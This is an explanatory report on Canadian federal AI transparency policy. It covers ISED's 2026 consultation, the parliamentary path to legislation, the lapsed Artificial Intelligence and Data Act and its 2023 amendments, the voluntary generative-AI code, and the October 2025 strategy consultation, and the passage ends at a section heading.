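# Canada's 2026 AI Transparency Consultation and the Path to Federal AI Rules

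## What the consultation was and how federal AI rules are made

Between 23 July and 23 September 2026, the Canadian government asked the public whether it should do more to make artificial intelligence (AI) systems transparent, and if so how. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada (ISED), the federal department for industry and technology policy, ran the consultation. People could fill in an anonymous online survey or email written comments. The questions covered five areas: identifying AI-generated content, knowing when one is dealing with an AI system, information about how AI systems work, serious incidents, and the activity of AI agents. AI agents are systems that take actions for a user, such as buying goods or sending email.

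Evan Solomon, the Minister of Artificial Intelligence and Digital Innovation, announced the consultation on its opening day. The Government of Canada (2026) invited citizens, residents, businesses, researchers, civil society organizations, and First Nations, Inuit and Métis groups to take part. ISED said on its consultation page, *Have your say on advancing AI transparency in Canada* (2026), that it would treat submissions as public documents and might post them online. It promised to publish a summary, called a "What We Heard" report, and said it might use AI tools to process the submissions if it received enough of them.

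The consultation asked for views through a discussion paper, ISED's *Enhancing trust in artificial intelligence through increased transparency*, which gave background on each area and a list of questions. It did not include a draft law. The paper followed from AI for All, the national AI strategy, which the government launched on 4 June 2026. ISED wrote that the strategy commits the government to work on AI transparency but "does not predetermine the outcomes", which left open the option of no new rules. The law firm Miller Thomson, writing for business clients before the deadline, read the consultation the same way, but warned that the results could feed into later legislation, regulation or mandatory standards.

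### What transparency means, and for whom

ISED uses "transparency" broadly to mean the availability of information about when someone is using an AI system, how the system works, what it can do and where it fails. How much information is enough depends on who needs it. A shopper talking to a customer service chatbot may only need to know that it is not a person. A worker whose performance is scored by an algorithm would want to know which factors count and how to contest the result. A business buying an AI product needs technical documentation. A regulator or auditor might need access to the system's design and outputs, plus a record of which company made which decision. A researcher may be better served by aggregate data on where organizations use AI and what harm results.

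These needs call for different kinds of disclosure. A one-line notice helps the shopper but is nearly useless to the auditor, who wants a file so detailed that it would overwhelm the shopper. ISED concedes that transparency will not address every risk, and presents disclosure as a foundation for informed choices, accountability and, where appropriate, further government action. Telling a job applicant that software ranked her application does not make the ranking fair, although it may give her a reason to ask whether it was.

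The other question is who should supply the information. ISED sorts the people and companies involved into three roles. Developers build AI models and systems, deployers put them into the products and services they offer, and users are the people and organizations that use those products and services. If a furniture shop's website has a chatbot that runs on another company's language model, the company that built the model is the developer, the shop is the deployer, and a customer who asks the chatbot about a refund is the user.

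A shop that deploys a chatbot built on another company's model can easily tell a customer that she is talking to a machine, but it probably does not know what data went into the model. The developer knows, at least roughly, but may not know what instructions the shop gave the chatbot about refunds. A rule that put every duty on either company would therefore require it to disclose information it does not have. The roles can also overlap, since a firm that offers the public a chatbot running on its own model is both developer and deployer. Many AI systems never reach consumers because businesses sell them to other businesses for jobs such as moving data between databases. ISED concludes that responsibility does not fall neatly on a single actor, and it asked respondents who should disclose what in each of the five areas.

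### From a consultation to a rule in force

If the government wants a binding rule, much of the process comes after a consultation. The Library of Parliament guide *The Legislative Process* (Barnes, 2025) divides the path of a government bill into four stages: Cabinet, Parliament, royal assent and coming into force.

Consultation belongs to the Cabinet stage. Officials first consider whether a policy needs legislation, and the minister may then let them consult outside groups, provinces and other departments before anyone drafts a bill. If the government chooses to legislate, the department submits a Memorandum to Cabinet, asking it to approve the policy and authorize the Department of Justice to draft a bill. Other departments comment on the memorandum, a Cabinet committee reviews it, and the full Cabinet must ratify the committee's report. The drafters write the bill, in English and French,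 only after that ratification. The 2026 consultation came at the very start of this process, and arguably slightly before it, since ISED was still asking whether legislation was the right tool.

A bill then goes through both houses of Parliament, usually starting in the elected House of Commons. At first reading, a minister introduces it without debate. At second reading, members debate its general principle and scope but cannot change the wording. Most of the detailed work happens at the committee stage, where a smaller group of members hears witnesses, goes through the bill clause by clause and votes on amendments. The whole House can amend the text again at the report stage, and it decides on the final version at third reading.

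Once the House has approved a bill's principle at second reading, committee amendments must stay within that principle, according to *Legislative Process* in the guide to House of Commons procedure. This makes it hard to add AI provisions to a bill about something else, or to expand a narrow bill into a general AI law. A minister can avoid the restriction by sending the bill to committee before second reading, which leaves members free to propose changes to its scope.

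Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act, is partway through this process. The government introduced it in 2026 to regulate social media services and some chatbots. The House debated it over three days in October, and by early November it was before the Commons heritage committee, which planned at least 16 hours of hearings. The culture minister, Marc Miller, defended the bill there on 1 December, according to *Fixing the Safe Social Media Act* (2026) by Michael Geist, a law professor who testified the same day. *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026), a MediaPolicy.ca post from 5 December, suggests that the text is likely to change. After the committee finishes, the bill must still go through report stage and third reading, and then the Senate.

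The Senate, whose members are appointed, puts a bill through much the same readings. Both houses must pass an identical text, so if senators amend a bill, it goes back to the Commons, which can accept, reject or alter the changes. The Senate often accepts the Commons' decision. The bill becomes an act when the Governor General, who represents the Crown, gives it royal assent.

An act can become law before it takes effect. Parliament can set a starting date in the act or leave the date to the Governor in Council, meaning the Governor General acting on Cabinet's advice. If the act does neither, it takes effect on royal assent. Some acts have gone decades without a starting date. Parliament responded with the Statutes Repeal Act, in force since 2010, which provides for the repeal of legislation that has not come into force within ten years of assent.

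Much of the practical content comes later still, in regulations. Ministers or Cabinet make these detailed rules under powers given by an act, and breaking them can lead to legal penalties, as breaking the act can. The Government of Canada's *Cabinet Directive on Regulation* sets out the procedure. A department normally publishes its draft, with a cost-benefit analysis, in Part I of the Canada Gazette, the government's official journal. The public usually has 30 days to comment. The minimum can be 70 days for technical regulations that may significantly affect international trade, which could be relevant to AI because many of the systems Canadians use come from abroad. The final text appears in Part II.

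People often disagree about how much a government should leave to this last step. Geist's *Has the Government Read Its Own Bill?* (2026) criticizes Bill C-34 for leaving dozens of key issues to future regulations. One member of Parliament replied in the October debate that settling them all in the bill would make it 1,500 pages long, which Geist finds implausible. When an act leaves this much to regulations, a company that reads it on the day of royal assent may still not know exactly what it has to do.

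### Why unfinished bills die

A bill can also die before it passes if the session in which it was introduced ends. Each Parliament runs from one general election to the next and has one or more sessions. Prorogation ends a session, while dissolution ends the whole Parliament and leads to an election. The Crown does both on the Prime Minister's advice, and neither needs a vote in Parliament, according to the Senate of Canada's *Prorogation and Dissolution*.

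In both cases, government bills without royal assent cease to exist, or "die on the Order Paper" (the official agenda of each house). A government can bring them back more easily after prorogation, when the House of Commons can vote to reinstate a bill in the new session or a minister can introduce it again as a new bill. The House of Commons' *Parliamentary Cycle* describes no such shortcut after dissolution, which terminates all incomplete business.

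Federal AI legislation has already lapsed this way once. On 6 January 2025, Prime Minister Justin Trudeau announced his resignation and Governor General Mary Simon prorogued Parliament. All legislation then before either house lapsed, according to The Wire Report's *Four cyber bills dead on the order paper as Parliament prorogued* (2025). This included the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA), the government's attempt at a general AI law. An election that April then ruled out reinstating the bill. The Canada Elections Act sets the next election for October 2029 unless Parliament is dissolved sooner, so any AI bill that comes out of the 2026 consultation has at most until then to pass.

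### The tools other than legislation

ISED listed several ways to promote transparency, and a statute is only one of them. They differ most in whether anybody has to comply.

| Instrument | Whom it binds | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Act of Parliament and its regulations | Everyone within its scope | The federal privacy act for business |
| Technical standard | No one, unless a law or contract adopts it | Standards for certifying how a company manages AI |
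| Voluntary code or guidance | No one | Canada's 2023 code of conduct for advanced generative AI |
| Procurement requirement | Companies that sell to the government, through their contracts | A condition that a supplier document its AI system |
| Research and development | No one | Work that the Canadian AI Safety Institute funds |
| Literacy programme | No one | Public education on recognizing AI-generated images |

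A standard is a technical specification that experts agree on, and companies can normally ignore it. But the federal directive on regulation lets departments incorporate an outside standard by reference, which means a regulation cites the document and makes compliance compulsory. A voluntary specification for marking AI-generated images could become law this way without Parliament debating its technical content, provided an act had already granted the power to regulate the subject.

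Procurement gives the government influence over its suppliers because it is a large customer, but no influence over companies that sell it nothing. Still, a supplier that has prepared documentation for one large buyer may well be able to give it to others with little extra work. The 2023 code of conduct is weaker. Companies that sign it make public commitments, but ISED itself describes the code as voluntary and not enforceable.

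The department expects an effective approach to combine several of these tools. That fits the government's general policy that departments should assess non-regulatory options as well as regulation before settling on a rule.

### Laws that already reach AI

Canada has no general AI statute, but many older laws apply to AI because they govern what people and organizations do, whatever tools they use. The Canadian Human Rights Act prohibits a bank from rejecting loan applicants because of their race, whether a clerk or a model makes the decision. The Personal Information Protection and Electronic Documents Act (PIPEDA) covers how businesses collect, use and disclose personal information, and the Privacy Act does the same for the federal government. The Criminal Code applies to fraud committed with a cloned voice. Copyright law protects creators against certain uses of their work, with some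 exceptions. Sectoral laws cover particular products, such as the Food and Drugs Act for medical devices that contain AI and the Motor Vehicle Safety Act for cars.

Shortly before the consultation, Parliament had also passed Bill C-16, which includes provisions against sexualized deepfakes made without the subject's consent, and Bill C-25, which includes provisions against AI-enabled misinformation in elections. But ISED states that Canada does not currently require developers or deployers of generative AI to disclose AI-generated content.

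Some provinces have acted before the federal government in areas they control, which include most employment. Since 1 January 2026, Ontario has required employers that use AI to screen, assess or select applicants to disclose this in any publicly advertised job posting. The employer remains responsible for the disclosure even when a recruiting firm does the screening. Employers with fewer than 25 employees are exempt, as are the provincial Crown and its agencies. Federally regulated employers, such as banks, fall outside the province's employment standards.

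The Ontario rule also shows how an act and its regulations divide up the requirements. The provincial legislature created the duty by amending the Employment Standards Act, but a separate regulation, the Government of Ontario's *O. Reg. 476/24* (2024), sets the 25-employee threshold and defines "artificial intelligence". The definition covers any machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions, recommendations or decisions, so it may include fairly simple software as well as the latest language models.

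According to the Government of Ontario's *Requirements related to publicly advertised job postings*, an employer need only state that it uses AI to screen, assess or select applicants. It need not describe the system, and applicants do not find out which factors the system weighs or how to challenge the outcome, which is the sort of information ISED had in mind for workers facing algorithmic assessments. Although the required disclosure is modest, a court can fine a corporation up to $100,000 for a first conviction under the Employment Standards Act and up to $500,000 for a third.

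## 2022 to January 2025: the AI bill that failed and the voluntary code

François-Philippe Champagne, then the Minister of Innovation, Science and Industry, introduced Bill C-27 in the House of Commons on 16 June 2022. It contained three proposed acts. One would have replaced PIPEDA's privacy rules for business, which Bill C-36 now sets out to do, and another would have created a tribunal for privacy cases. The third was AIDA. It never became law, but four of the five areas in ISED's 2026 discussion paper, all except AI agents, appear in the bill or in the government's later proposed amendments.

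### What AIDA would have regulated

AIDA rested on the federal power over trade and commerce, so it covered only private companies that design, develop, offer or operate AI systems in international or interprovincial trade. It exempted federal government institutions and any product or service controlled by the defence minister or the heads of two intelligence agencies, according to the Library of Parliament's legislative summary, *Bill C-27* (2022).

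The bill dealt with two kinds of damage. "Harm" meant that an individual suffered physical or psychological injury, financial loss or property damage. "Biased output" meant a decision, recommendation, prediction or piece of content that puts someone at a disadvantage, without justification, on a ground that the Canadian Human Rights Act prohibits, such as race or sex. The Government of Canada's *Canada Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (Companion document)*, published in March 2023, illustrates "justification" with a lending example. Income often correlates with race and gender, but it is also relevant to whether a person can repay a loan, so a lender's model could take it into account. If the model amplified the correlation, or treated proxies for race as signs of creditworthiness, its output would count as biased.

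Nearly all of the duties applied only to "high-impact systems", which the bill left Cabinet to define by regulation after royal assent. The government argued in the companion document that regulations could identify the right systems more precisely, fit with foreign rules such as the European Union's AI Act (then still a draft), and change with the technology. It said it would consider, among other things, how severe the possible harms were, how many people a system affected, whether they could realistically opt out, and whether another law already dealt with the risk. It also named some systems that interested it, including software that screens people for jobs or credit, biometric identification, online recommendation systems and self-driving vehicles. None of this would have bound the government when it wrote the regulations.

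The bill would have required a company responsible for an AI system to assess first whether the system was high-impact (section 7). If it was, the company would have had to take measures to identify, assess and reduce the risks of harm and biased output (section 8), then monitor whether people followed those measures and whether they worked (section 9). It would also have had to keep general records of all this, including the reasons for its initial assessment (section 10). If the system caused material harm or was likely to, the company would have had to notify the minister as soon as feasible (section 12). The bill did not define "material harm", but the law firm Blakes expected regulations to do so (*Federal government proposes new law*).

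The minister could order a company to hand over its records, to pay for an audit if there were reasonable grounds to suspect a breach, and to fix what the audit found. The minister could also order a company to stop using a high-impact system that created a serious risk of imminent harm. A court could fine a company that broke its duties up to the greater of $10 million and 3% of its global revenue. The bill also created three crimes, such as knowingly or recklessly releasing a system that causes serious harm. The maximum fine for these was the greater of $25 million and 5% of global revenue, and an individual could go to prison for up to five years less a day.

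The government planned to spend two years after royal assent consulting on regulations, drafting them and consulting again, and it did not expect the act to take effect before 2025. For the first few years after that, it intended to focus on education and voluntary compliance. Administrative penalties, which a regulator could impose without a prosecution, needed their own regulations.

The bill made the minister responsible for enforcement. It allowed the minister to designate a senior official as Artificial Intelligence and Data Commissioner and to delegate powers other than the power to make regulations to that person. The commissioner would have worked inside ISED. Blakes contrasted this arrangement with that of the Privacy Commissioner, who is an independent agent of Parliament.

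### The transparency duties, clause by clause

Section 11 contained AIDA's main duty to inform the public. *Proposed Amendments to Part 3 of Bill C-27* (Austin, Akinremi and Di Felice, 2023) sets out the original wording and the government's later changes.

Subsection 11(1) would have required a company that made a high-impact system available for use to publish a plain-language description of it on a public website. The description had to cover the system's intended use, the types of content, decisions, recommendations or predictions it was supposed to produce, and the measures in place against harm and bias. Subsection 11(2) would have required the same of a company that managed the system's operation, roughly what ISED now calls a deployer, except that its description had to cover the system's actual use and output. Under both subsections, regulations could add items to the description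 and set when and how it had to be published.

For example, a vendor of software that ranks applicants for warehouse jobs would have had to explain that the software was built to help recruiters sort those applications. A retailer that ran the software would have had to explain how it used the rankings, for instance to suggest candidates to a recruiter or to reject people automatically. Anyone who read both pages could have noticed if the retailer was using the software outside its intended purpose.

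But the applicant would have had to know that the pages existed, and section 11 did not require the retailer to tell her that software had ranked her. By contrast, Ontario now requires employers to say in job postings that they use AI, but not to disclose anything about the system. The list in section 11 also left out error rates, test results and training data, although regulations could have added them.

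Other provisions sent information to the government, which could then decide whether to pass some of it on:

- Under sections 13 and 14, the minister could order a company to provide its records. For the more detailed records of a high-impact system, the minister needed reasonable grounds to believe that the system could cause harm or biased output.
- The notice of material harm under section 12 went to the minister, with no matching duty to tell the people affected or the public.
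- Section 18 let the minister order a company to publish information about how it had met its duties.
- Section 27 let the minister publish details of a company's violations where this was in the public interest.
- Section 28 let the minister publish information about a system without the company's consent, if there was a serious risk of imminent harm and publication was essential to prevent it.

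Sections 18, 27 and 28 of the bill protected confidential business information from disclosure, and the minister could not publish it even in an emergency. The bill defined the term as information that a company takes reasonable steps to keep private, that has economic value because it is private, and whose disclosure would cause the company a material financial loss or give its competitors a material gain.

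AIDA as introduced had no rule on labelling AI-generated images or on chatbots that users might mistake for people. OpenAI released ChatGPT five months after Champagne tabled the bill, and the government spent much of 2023 catching up.

### The amendments of November 2023

Champagne told the Commons industry committee on 26 September 2023 that the government would consider amendments. The committee asked for drafts two days later and received an overview in early October. The full text of the AIDA amendments arrived on 28 November, 17 months after the bill was introduced, with an annex in which ISED (2023) explained the changes. The amendments replaced nearly all the duties in sections 6 to 12.

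The government now proposed to define high-impact systems in a schedule to the act. A system would count if at least one of its intended uses fell into one of seven classes:

1. decisions about employment, including hiring, pay, promotion and termination;
2. decisions about whether to provide a service to someone, at what cost and with what priority;
3. biometric identification without consent, or the use of biometrics to assess behaviour or state of mind;
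4. moderating or ranking content on online platforms;
5. health care and emergency services, apart from medical devices that other law already covers;
6. decisions by courts and administrative bodies about individuals;
7. assistance to police in law enforcement.

Cabinet could add, change or remove classes by regulation, but it would have to consider the effects on human rights, the severity of the harm, the circumstances of the people affected and whether another law was already adequate.

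The amendments also created a second regulated category for general-purpose systems, defined as those designed for use in many fields, including some their makers had not contemplated. This would have covered systems like ChatGPT. Before releasing one, a company would have had to assess its foreseeable adverse impacts, test its safeguards, and have a qualified third party assess whether the company had complied. The company would also have had to write a plain-language description of the system's capabilities, limitations and risks, and give it to users or, if the system was open to the public, publish it online.

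Section 7(1)(g) would have required companies to make "best efforts" to ensure that people could identify text, images, audio or video from a general-purpose system as AI-generated, either unaided or with free, publicly available software. ISED gave watermarking as an example and said it chose the softer standard because the technology was still in development. The same paragraph would also have required companies to take any measures that regulations prescribed for identifying AI output, and best efforts would not have been enough to meet that requirement. The government could have tightened the rule as watermarking improved, without returning to Parliament.

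Under a new section 6, if a person could foreseeably believe that she was communicating with another human, the company operating the AI system had to ensure that it told her clearly and without delay that it was an AI system. The rule applied to every AI system within the act's scope, whether or not it was high-impact or general-purpose. Consumer products that people could only talk to through a physical object, such as a talking toy, were exempt if the object or its packaging carried a prominent written statement.

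For high-impact systems, the amendments changed who received which information. The developer of an underlying model would give its business customers a "model card", with contents set by regulation. The company that put the finished system on the market would prepare a manual for the operator. Only the operator would still have to publish a description. This probably suited the way businesses share technical information, but it removed the vendor's public statement of intended use. Without that statement, the public could not make the comparison that the original section 11 had allowed.

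Incident reporting became more demanding. An operator with reasonable grounds to suspect that a system had caused serious harm, or that its safeguards were failing, would have to investigate. If the suspicion proved correct, the operator would have to shut the system down until it had better safeguards and report to the commissioner. ISED said this included near misses, where only luck or outside intervention had prevented serious harm.

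### The critics and the government's replies

Many of the objections began with how the government had written the bill. *Missed opportunities in AI regulation* (Brandusescu and Sieber, 2025) reports that ISED held no public consultation on AIDA before tabling it, then hosted more than 300 invitation-only meetings on Bill C-27, nine of them with civil society. ISED had held 30 public round tables on its wider digital policy in 2018, four years before AI appeared in any federal bill. The Dais, a policy institute at Toronto Metropolitan University, says in its *Submission on the Proposed Artificial Intelligence and Data Act* (2023) that AIDA surprised the policy community. It also cites an open letter in which 45 civil society organizations and experts asked Champagne to remove AIDA from Bill C-27 so that it could get separate attention.

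The government answered that consultation would come afterwards, and in its companion document it promised a broad process on the regulations, including on which systems should count as high-impact. In *Generative AI Systems*, a brief to the industry committee, Blair Attard-Frost (2023), a doctoral researcher at the University of Toronto, pointed out that the companion document was not legally binding, so the public had no guarantee that this consultation would happen. By November, Champagne could also cite the extensive feedback his office had received since he tabled the bill, and the amendments do respond to some of it. But that feedback came too late to affect the basic choices, such as limiting the act to the private sector.

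Critics who otherwise had little in common agreed that the bill was vague. In January 2023, technology lawyer Barry Sookman concluded that all of the bill's duties for AI systems depended on future regulations (Sookman, 2023). In *AIDA companion document overview and questions*, Sookman (2023) called the companion document an "information and marketing document" that did not answer the fundamental criticisms. Attard-Frost similarly argued that the bill guaranteed no specific protection to people whom AI might harm.

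The government conceded this point, and the seven classes improved the bill. A company that sold hiring software could have learned from the amended bill that it was covered, but not what its model card had to contain, which features for human oversight it had to build, or by what date its existing products had to comply, because all three depended on regulations. The Dais, which had seen the classes in outline, reported concerns among experts that such a specific list might leave out important uses, such as those in financial services or immigration.

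Critics also objected that ISED would both promote and regulate the same industry. Brandusescu and Sieber compare it to the nuclear agencies that once had both jobs, a standard example of how this combination fails. At a round table that the Dais co-hosted in October 2023, the commissioner's lack of independence was called "the most glaring travesty" of AIDA. The Dais wanted Parliament to appoint the commissioner.

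The government's defence, in the companion document, was that AI regulation was new and would change fast, so enforcement decisions would affect policy, and the two functions needed to work closely together under the minister in the early years. The amendments then partly addressed the critics' concerns by giving the commissioner direct power to investigate and audit companies and requiring an annual public report. The minister could ask for an audit, but the commissioner had to refuse, with written reasons, if there were no reasonable grounds for one. It would still have been hard to call the commissioner independent, because the role would have stayed within ISED and only the minister could have ordered a company to change or withdraw a system.

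Brandusescu and Sieber argue that neither the original bill nor the amendments addressed workers' rights, including those of workers outside Canada, such as content moderators traumatized by violent and abusive material. The Logic's *Digital rights advocates say Ottawa's AI law still needs work* also reported calls for the act to cover workers' rights and collective harms. Brandusescu and Sieber's claim is slightly too broad for the amendments, whose first class of high-impact systems covered hiring, pay and dismissal. That class might also have covered the automated pay-setting at Uber that they cite, if "employment" included drivers. But the amendments gave workers no right to contest a decision and did not address the conditions of people who label data or moderate content.

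The government responded less fully to artists' concerns. Attard-Frost's brief describes how developers train generative AI on creative work without permission or payment. One example is Sam Yang, a Toronto artist who found that AI systems had used as many as 300 copyrighted works to produce derivative images. Attard-Frost wanted the government to withdraw AIDA until it had consulted properly. The amendments would have required companies to adopt measures concerning their training data and keep records about it, but they left the details to regulations and did not require companies to publish the records. ISED's annex does not mention copyright.

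The Dais also criticized the exemption for government, which left out AI used by federal police, border and immigration authorities. ISED replied that public institutions must already follow the Charter of Rights and Freedoms and an internal directive on automated decisions, and that AIDA would apply to systems that companies sell to them. The amendments addressed collective harms, such as election interference, by requiring Cabinet to weigh effects on society when it revised the list of classes, but the definition of harm still referred only to individuals.

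Businesses also objected. According to ISED, developers feared liability for what happened after they sold a system, and companies in general worried about the cost of complying with different definitions in different countries. The amendments separated the duties of model developers, system vendors and operators, brought the definition of AI closer to the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development's (OECD), and clarified that companies need not demonstrate compliance during research and development.

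### Why the bill died

The House debated Bill C-27 at second reading on six days between November 2022 and April 2023. On 24 April it approved the bill in two votes, 205 to 109 and 203 to 112, according to the Parliament of Canada's *C-27, 44th Parliament, 1st session* (2022). The industry committee first met on the bill five months later. It held 34 meetings, the last on 26 September 2024, but had not sent the bill back to the House when the session ended on 6 January 2025. The bill and the government's amendments to it then lapsed.

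The two documented causes of the bill's failure are that the committee did not finish its work and that prorogation then ended the session. Parliament's record contains no explanation of why the committee stopped meeting on the bill in late September, more than three months before prorogation.

Brandusescu and Sieber argue that the flaws in AIDA and in its drafting provoked so much criticism that the bill was delayed and died as a result. Attard-Frost had similarly warned in June 2023 that the failure to consult would slow the legislation down rather than make it more agile. These arguments have some support, because the government had to rewrite most of AIDA's duties midway through the committee's study, which probably added to the delay.

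But this is an interpretation, and there is probably not enough in the record to settle it. The committee was studying three acts at once, so disputes over the privacy act or the tribunal may have taken as much time as AIDA did. Even if the committee had worked faster, the bill would still have had to pass the report stage, third reading and every stage in the Senate. The minister who took over the AI file in May 2025 promised not to bring AIDA back.

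### The voluntary code

While AIDA was in committee, the government also pursued a faster measure, a voluntary code of conduct for advanced generative AI systems (the Code). Champagne launched it on 27 September 2023, the day after his first committee appearance on the bill. The OECD's entry on the *Voluntary Code of Conduct* (2026) dates the start of the preceding consultation to early August, less than two months before the launch.

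The Code covers systems that people can adapt to many different uses. It distinguishes between developers and "managers", who run a system's operations, and asks more of both when a system is available to the public. ISED (2023) lists four measures under transparency. Developers of publicly available systems should:

- publish information on the system's capabilities and limitations;
- develop and implement a reliable and free way to detect content that the system generates, such as watermarking, starting with audio and video;
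- publish a description of the types of training data they used, and of what they did to identify and reduce risks.

Under the fourth measure, if people could mistake a system for a human, its managers should clearly and prominently identify it as AI, whether or not the public has access to it.

These commitments resemble the amendments that the government sent to the committee two months later, but there are some differences.

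| Subject | AIDA as introduced | Amendments, November 2023 | The Code |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Telling people they are dealing with AI | No duty | Operators of any AI system that could pass for a human | Managers of advanced generative systems that could pass for a human |
| Detecting AI output | No duty | Best efforts for text, images, audio and video, plus any measures set by regulation | A free detection method, with audio-visual content first |
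| Describing the system | Public description of high-impact systems | Description of general-purpose systems by the supplier, and of high-impact systems by the operator | Capabilities and limitations of public systems |
| Training data | No duty to publish | Records, with no duty to publish | Published description of the types of data |
| Incidents | Notice of material harm to the minister | Shutdown and a report to the commissioner | Developers keep a database of reported incidents |

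The Code went further on training data than either version of the bill. It was easier for the government to request more because agreeing to the Code was voluntary.

ISED's page lists 46 signatories. They include the Canadian language-model developer Cohere, technology companies such as IBM, BlackBerry and OpenText, the bank CIBC, the telecommunications company TELUS, and the country's three main AI research institutes, Amii, Mila and the Vector Institute. Several others, such as the body that regulates real estate brokers in Quebec, are unlikely to build advanced generative AI. ISED's *Frequently asked questions for the Voluntary Code of Conduct* gives ChatGPT, Midjourney, Bard and Llama as good examples of systems that should be subject to the measures. The companies that make them, OpenAI, Midjourney, Google and Meta, are not on the list, and neither are Microsoft, Amazon and Anthropic.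 Some of these companies may follow much of the Code anyway, without having committed to it.

The Code itself does not legally bind the companies that sign it. It has no basis in statute, gives no regulator the power to inspect, and sets no penalty for companies that ignore their commitments. The Government of Canada's *Minister Champagne launches voluntary code of conduct* (2023) describes the measures as ones that organizations "are encouraged to apply". Existing laws such as PIPEDA still apply to signatories.

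ISED's *Question Period Note* (2024), a set of suggested answers for the minister, presented the Code as a set of practices that firms could implement immediately. The Canadian Chamber of Commerce's *Submission to Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada (ISED)* supported rules for generative AI but asked that the Code remain voluntary and non-binding until AIDA received royal assent.

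ISED's *Voluntary Code of Conduct* (2023) originally asked firms to apply its measures "in advance of binding regulation" under AIDA. ISED has since removed that wording from its own page, but it remains in *Voluntary Code of Conduct* (2025), a description that Canada's contact point gave the OECD. ISED's 2026 discussion paper presents the Code simply as guidance on managing AI risks.

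## May 2025 to May 2026: a new minister, a 30-day consultation and the Tumbler Ridge shooting

Prime Minister Mark Carney's government created a ministry for AI and digital innovation in May 2025 and made Evan Solomon Canada's first AI minister. In his first speech as minister, on 10 June, Solomon said Canada would move away from "over-indexing on warnings and regulation" so that the economy could benefit from AI, according to Global News' *AI minister says focus is more on economic benefits, less on regulation* (2025). He said his regulatory work would focus on privacy and data protection. He argued that limits on AI had not worked internationally, because neither the United States nor China wanted any, and that it would be a "waste of time" for Canada to act alone. He still expected some regulation, which the government would put together in steps.

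In the speech, Solomon said AIDA was "not gone" but that the government had to re-examine it. Soon afterwards, in an interview for BetaKit's *"Light, tight, right" regulation*, he said the government would not revive the bill but was considering which parts to carry forward. "We are not going to just repeat what happened," he said, and called for rules that were "light, tight, [and] right". Judging by his other remarks, he wanted rules that left companies mostly free to develop AI but were stricter where it could hurt people. He told a lunch for chief executives that Canada should not abandon risk mitigation, but should also not "choke off our innovators".

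Solomon set four priorities: a larger Canadian AI industry, wider adoption, public trust, and sovereignty over the technology. Transparency was not one of them, but he argued that Canadians would adopt AI widely only if they trusted it. On that view, a disclosure rule that increased trust could help the economy as well as protect consumers. Many people who answered his first public consultation linked trust to transparency.

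### The October 2025 sprint

ISED ran the consultation (the 2025 sprint) online from 1 to 31 October 2025 to gather ideas for a new national AI strategy. ISED asked 26 questions under eight headings. Solomon also appointed an AI Strategy Task Force, whose members wrote 32 reports. CPA Ontario's *Light, Tight, Right* (2025) gives the task force 26 members at its launch, but an ISED official put the number at 28 in the Standing Senate Committee on Transport and Communications' *Evidence* (2026).

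None of the 26 questions mentioned transparency, but three were about safety and trust: how Canada could build public trust while addressing the risks of AI, what "frameworks, standards, regulations and norms" would make AI products trustworthy, and how to engage citizens and businesses in responsible use. Seven were about commercializing AI and growing Canadian AI companies, including what supports would make the country's champions "own the podium".

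ISED's *Engagements on Canada's Next AI Strategy* (2026) reports that more than 11,300 people and organizations responded, making this the largest consultation in the department's history. They gave about 64,600 answers, an average of fewer than six each. About 83% took part as individuals. By their own description, 19% represented Canadian businesses, 13% were academics or researchers, and 2% were privacy advocates or legal professionals.

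Although ISED had not asked about transparency, many respondents brought it up. In the section on safety, they called for clear disclosures about AI use, independent audits and risk-based certification standards. Many distrusted generative AI in particular and wanted strict regulation with penalties. Task force members proposed public dashboards, trust labels and independent auditing platforms for monitoring AI systems. ISED also received almost 300 separate letters and policy papers, in which businesses asked for "transparent, risk-based frameworks" that fit with international standards, and government organizations asked for mandatory transparency and independent oversight.

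ISED found a "general consensus" that public trust depends on transparency, accountability and robust governance. Respondents probably agreed less than this suggests. A company that wants a transparent framework may mainly want rules it can understand, whereas someone who wants mandatory transparency expects companies to disclose information. ISED's summary does not give the number of respondents who wanted disclosure, or who wanted a law rather than a voluntary scheme. Even those figures would not measure public opinion, because respondents chose to take part. The sprint showed that many people wanted more transparency, but it left open what companies should disclose and to whom. ISED asked about both in its 2026 discussion paper.

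ISED used AI to analyse the answers. It ran them through SimpleSurvey, a commercial tool that detects keywords, topics and sentiment, and built its own system from four language models: Cohere's Command A, OpenAI's GPT-5 nano, Anthropic's Claude Haiku and Google's Gemini Flash. The models cleaned up the text and sorted each response into themes and subthemes. Staff checked the work at several stages, and ISED reports that the system put at least 90% of responses into the right category. Parts of the published summary paraphrase or copy the system's output.

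The department called this reporting "thorough, unbiased" and said it was months faster than traditional methods. But an accuracy of 90% could still leave around 6,500 answers in the wrong category. Those errors would hardly affect a theme that thousands of people raised, but they could easily hide an argument that only a few dozen made. ISED seems to have known about this problem, since it consulted outside experts, who suggested a way to refine the search for minority opinions. It also put the responses and the task force reports on the government's open data portal, so anyone can check the result. The same questions will matter for the 2026 consultation if ISED uses AI to process those submissions.

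### The complaint that it was rushed

In an open letter that October, while the sprint was still running, some civil society groups wrote that it disregarded the public's "known and wide-ranging concerns" about AI, including surveillance, racism and the erosion of labour rights. The first signatories included the British Columbia Civil Liberties Association, the digital rights group OpenMedia and dozens of academics. On 21 January 2026, more than 160 organizations launched their own People's Consultation on AI to gather submissions for an alternative strategy.

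One of these submissions, the International Civil Liberties Monitoring Group's *People's Consultation on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), argues that a 30-day window kept the people most affected by AI from participating fully, that the "hastily assembled" task force skewed towards industry, and that the questions put economic benefits ahead of human rights. The group, a coalition of 45 organizations, saw this as a repeat of AIDA, when, by its count, 216 of ISED's more than 300 meetings were with businesses. The group wanted someone other than the AI minister or the industry department to lead future consultations, because both have a mandate to promote the industry.

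The group also wanted Parliament to define high-risk systems in any future act itself, recognize harms to groups as well as individuals, and cover police and national security agencies. AIDA as introduced did none of these things. Under the group's proposal, Cabinet could add categories of high-risk systems by regulation but could not go below the minimum set in the act.

ISED presented the sprint as evidence of the government's "commitment to democratic engagement", and 11,300 responses in a month is a lot for a consultation on technology policy. But it is hard to tell from the total who was missing, and only about 3,100 respondents gave an age or a location. Four of them were under 18. Quebec, where more than a fifth of Canadians live, accounted for 7.6% of the locations, and the Northwest Territories for 0.06%, or about two respondents. The complaint about the questions also has some basis,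 since many of them dealt with growing companies. It is less clear that the civil society groups were right that the task force would favour industry's position, since its members disagreed about regulation.

### How the task force split

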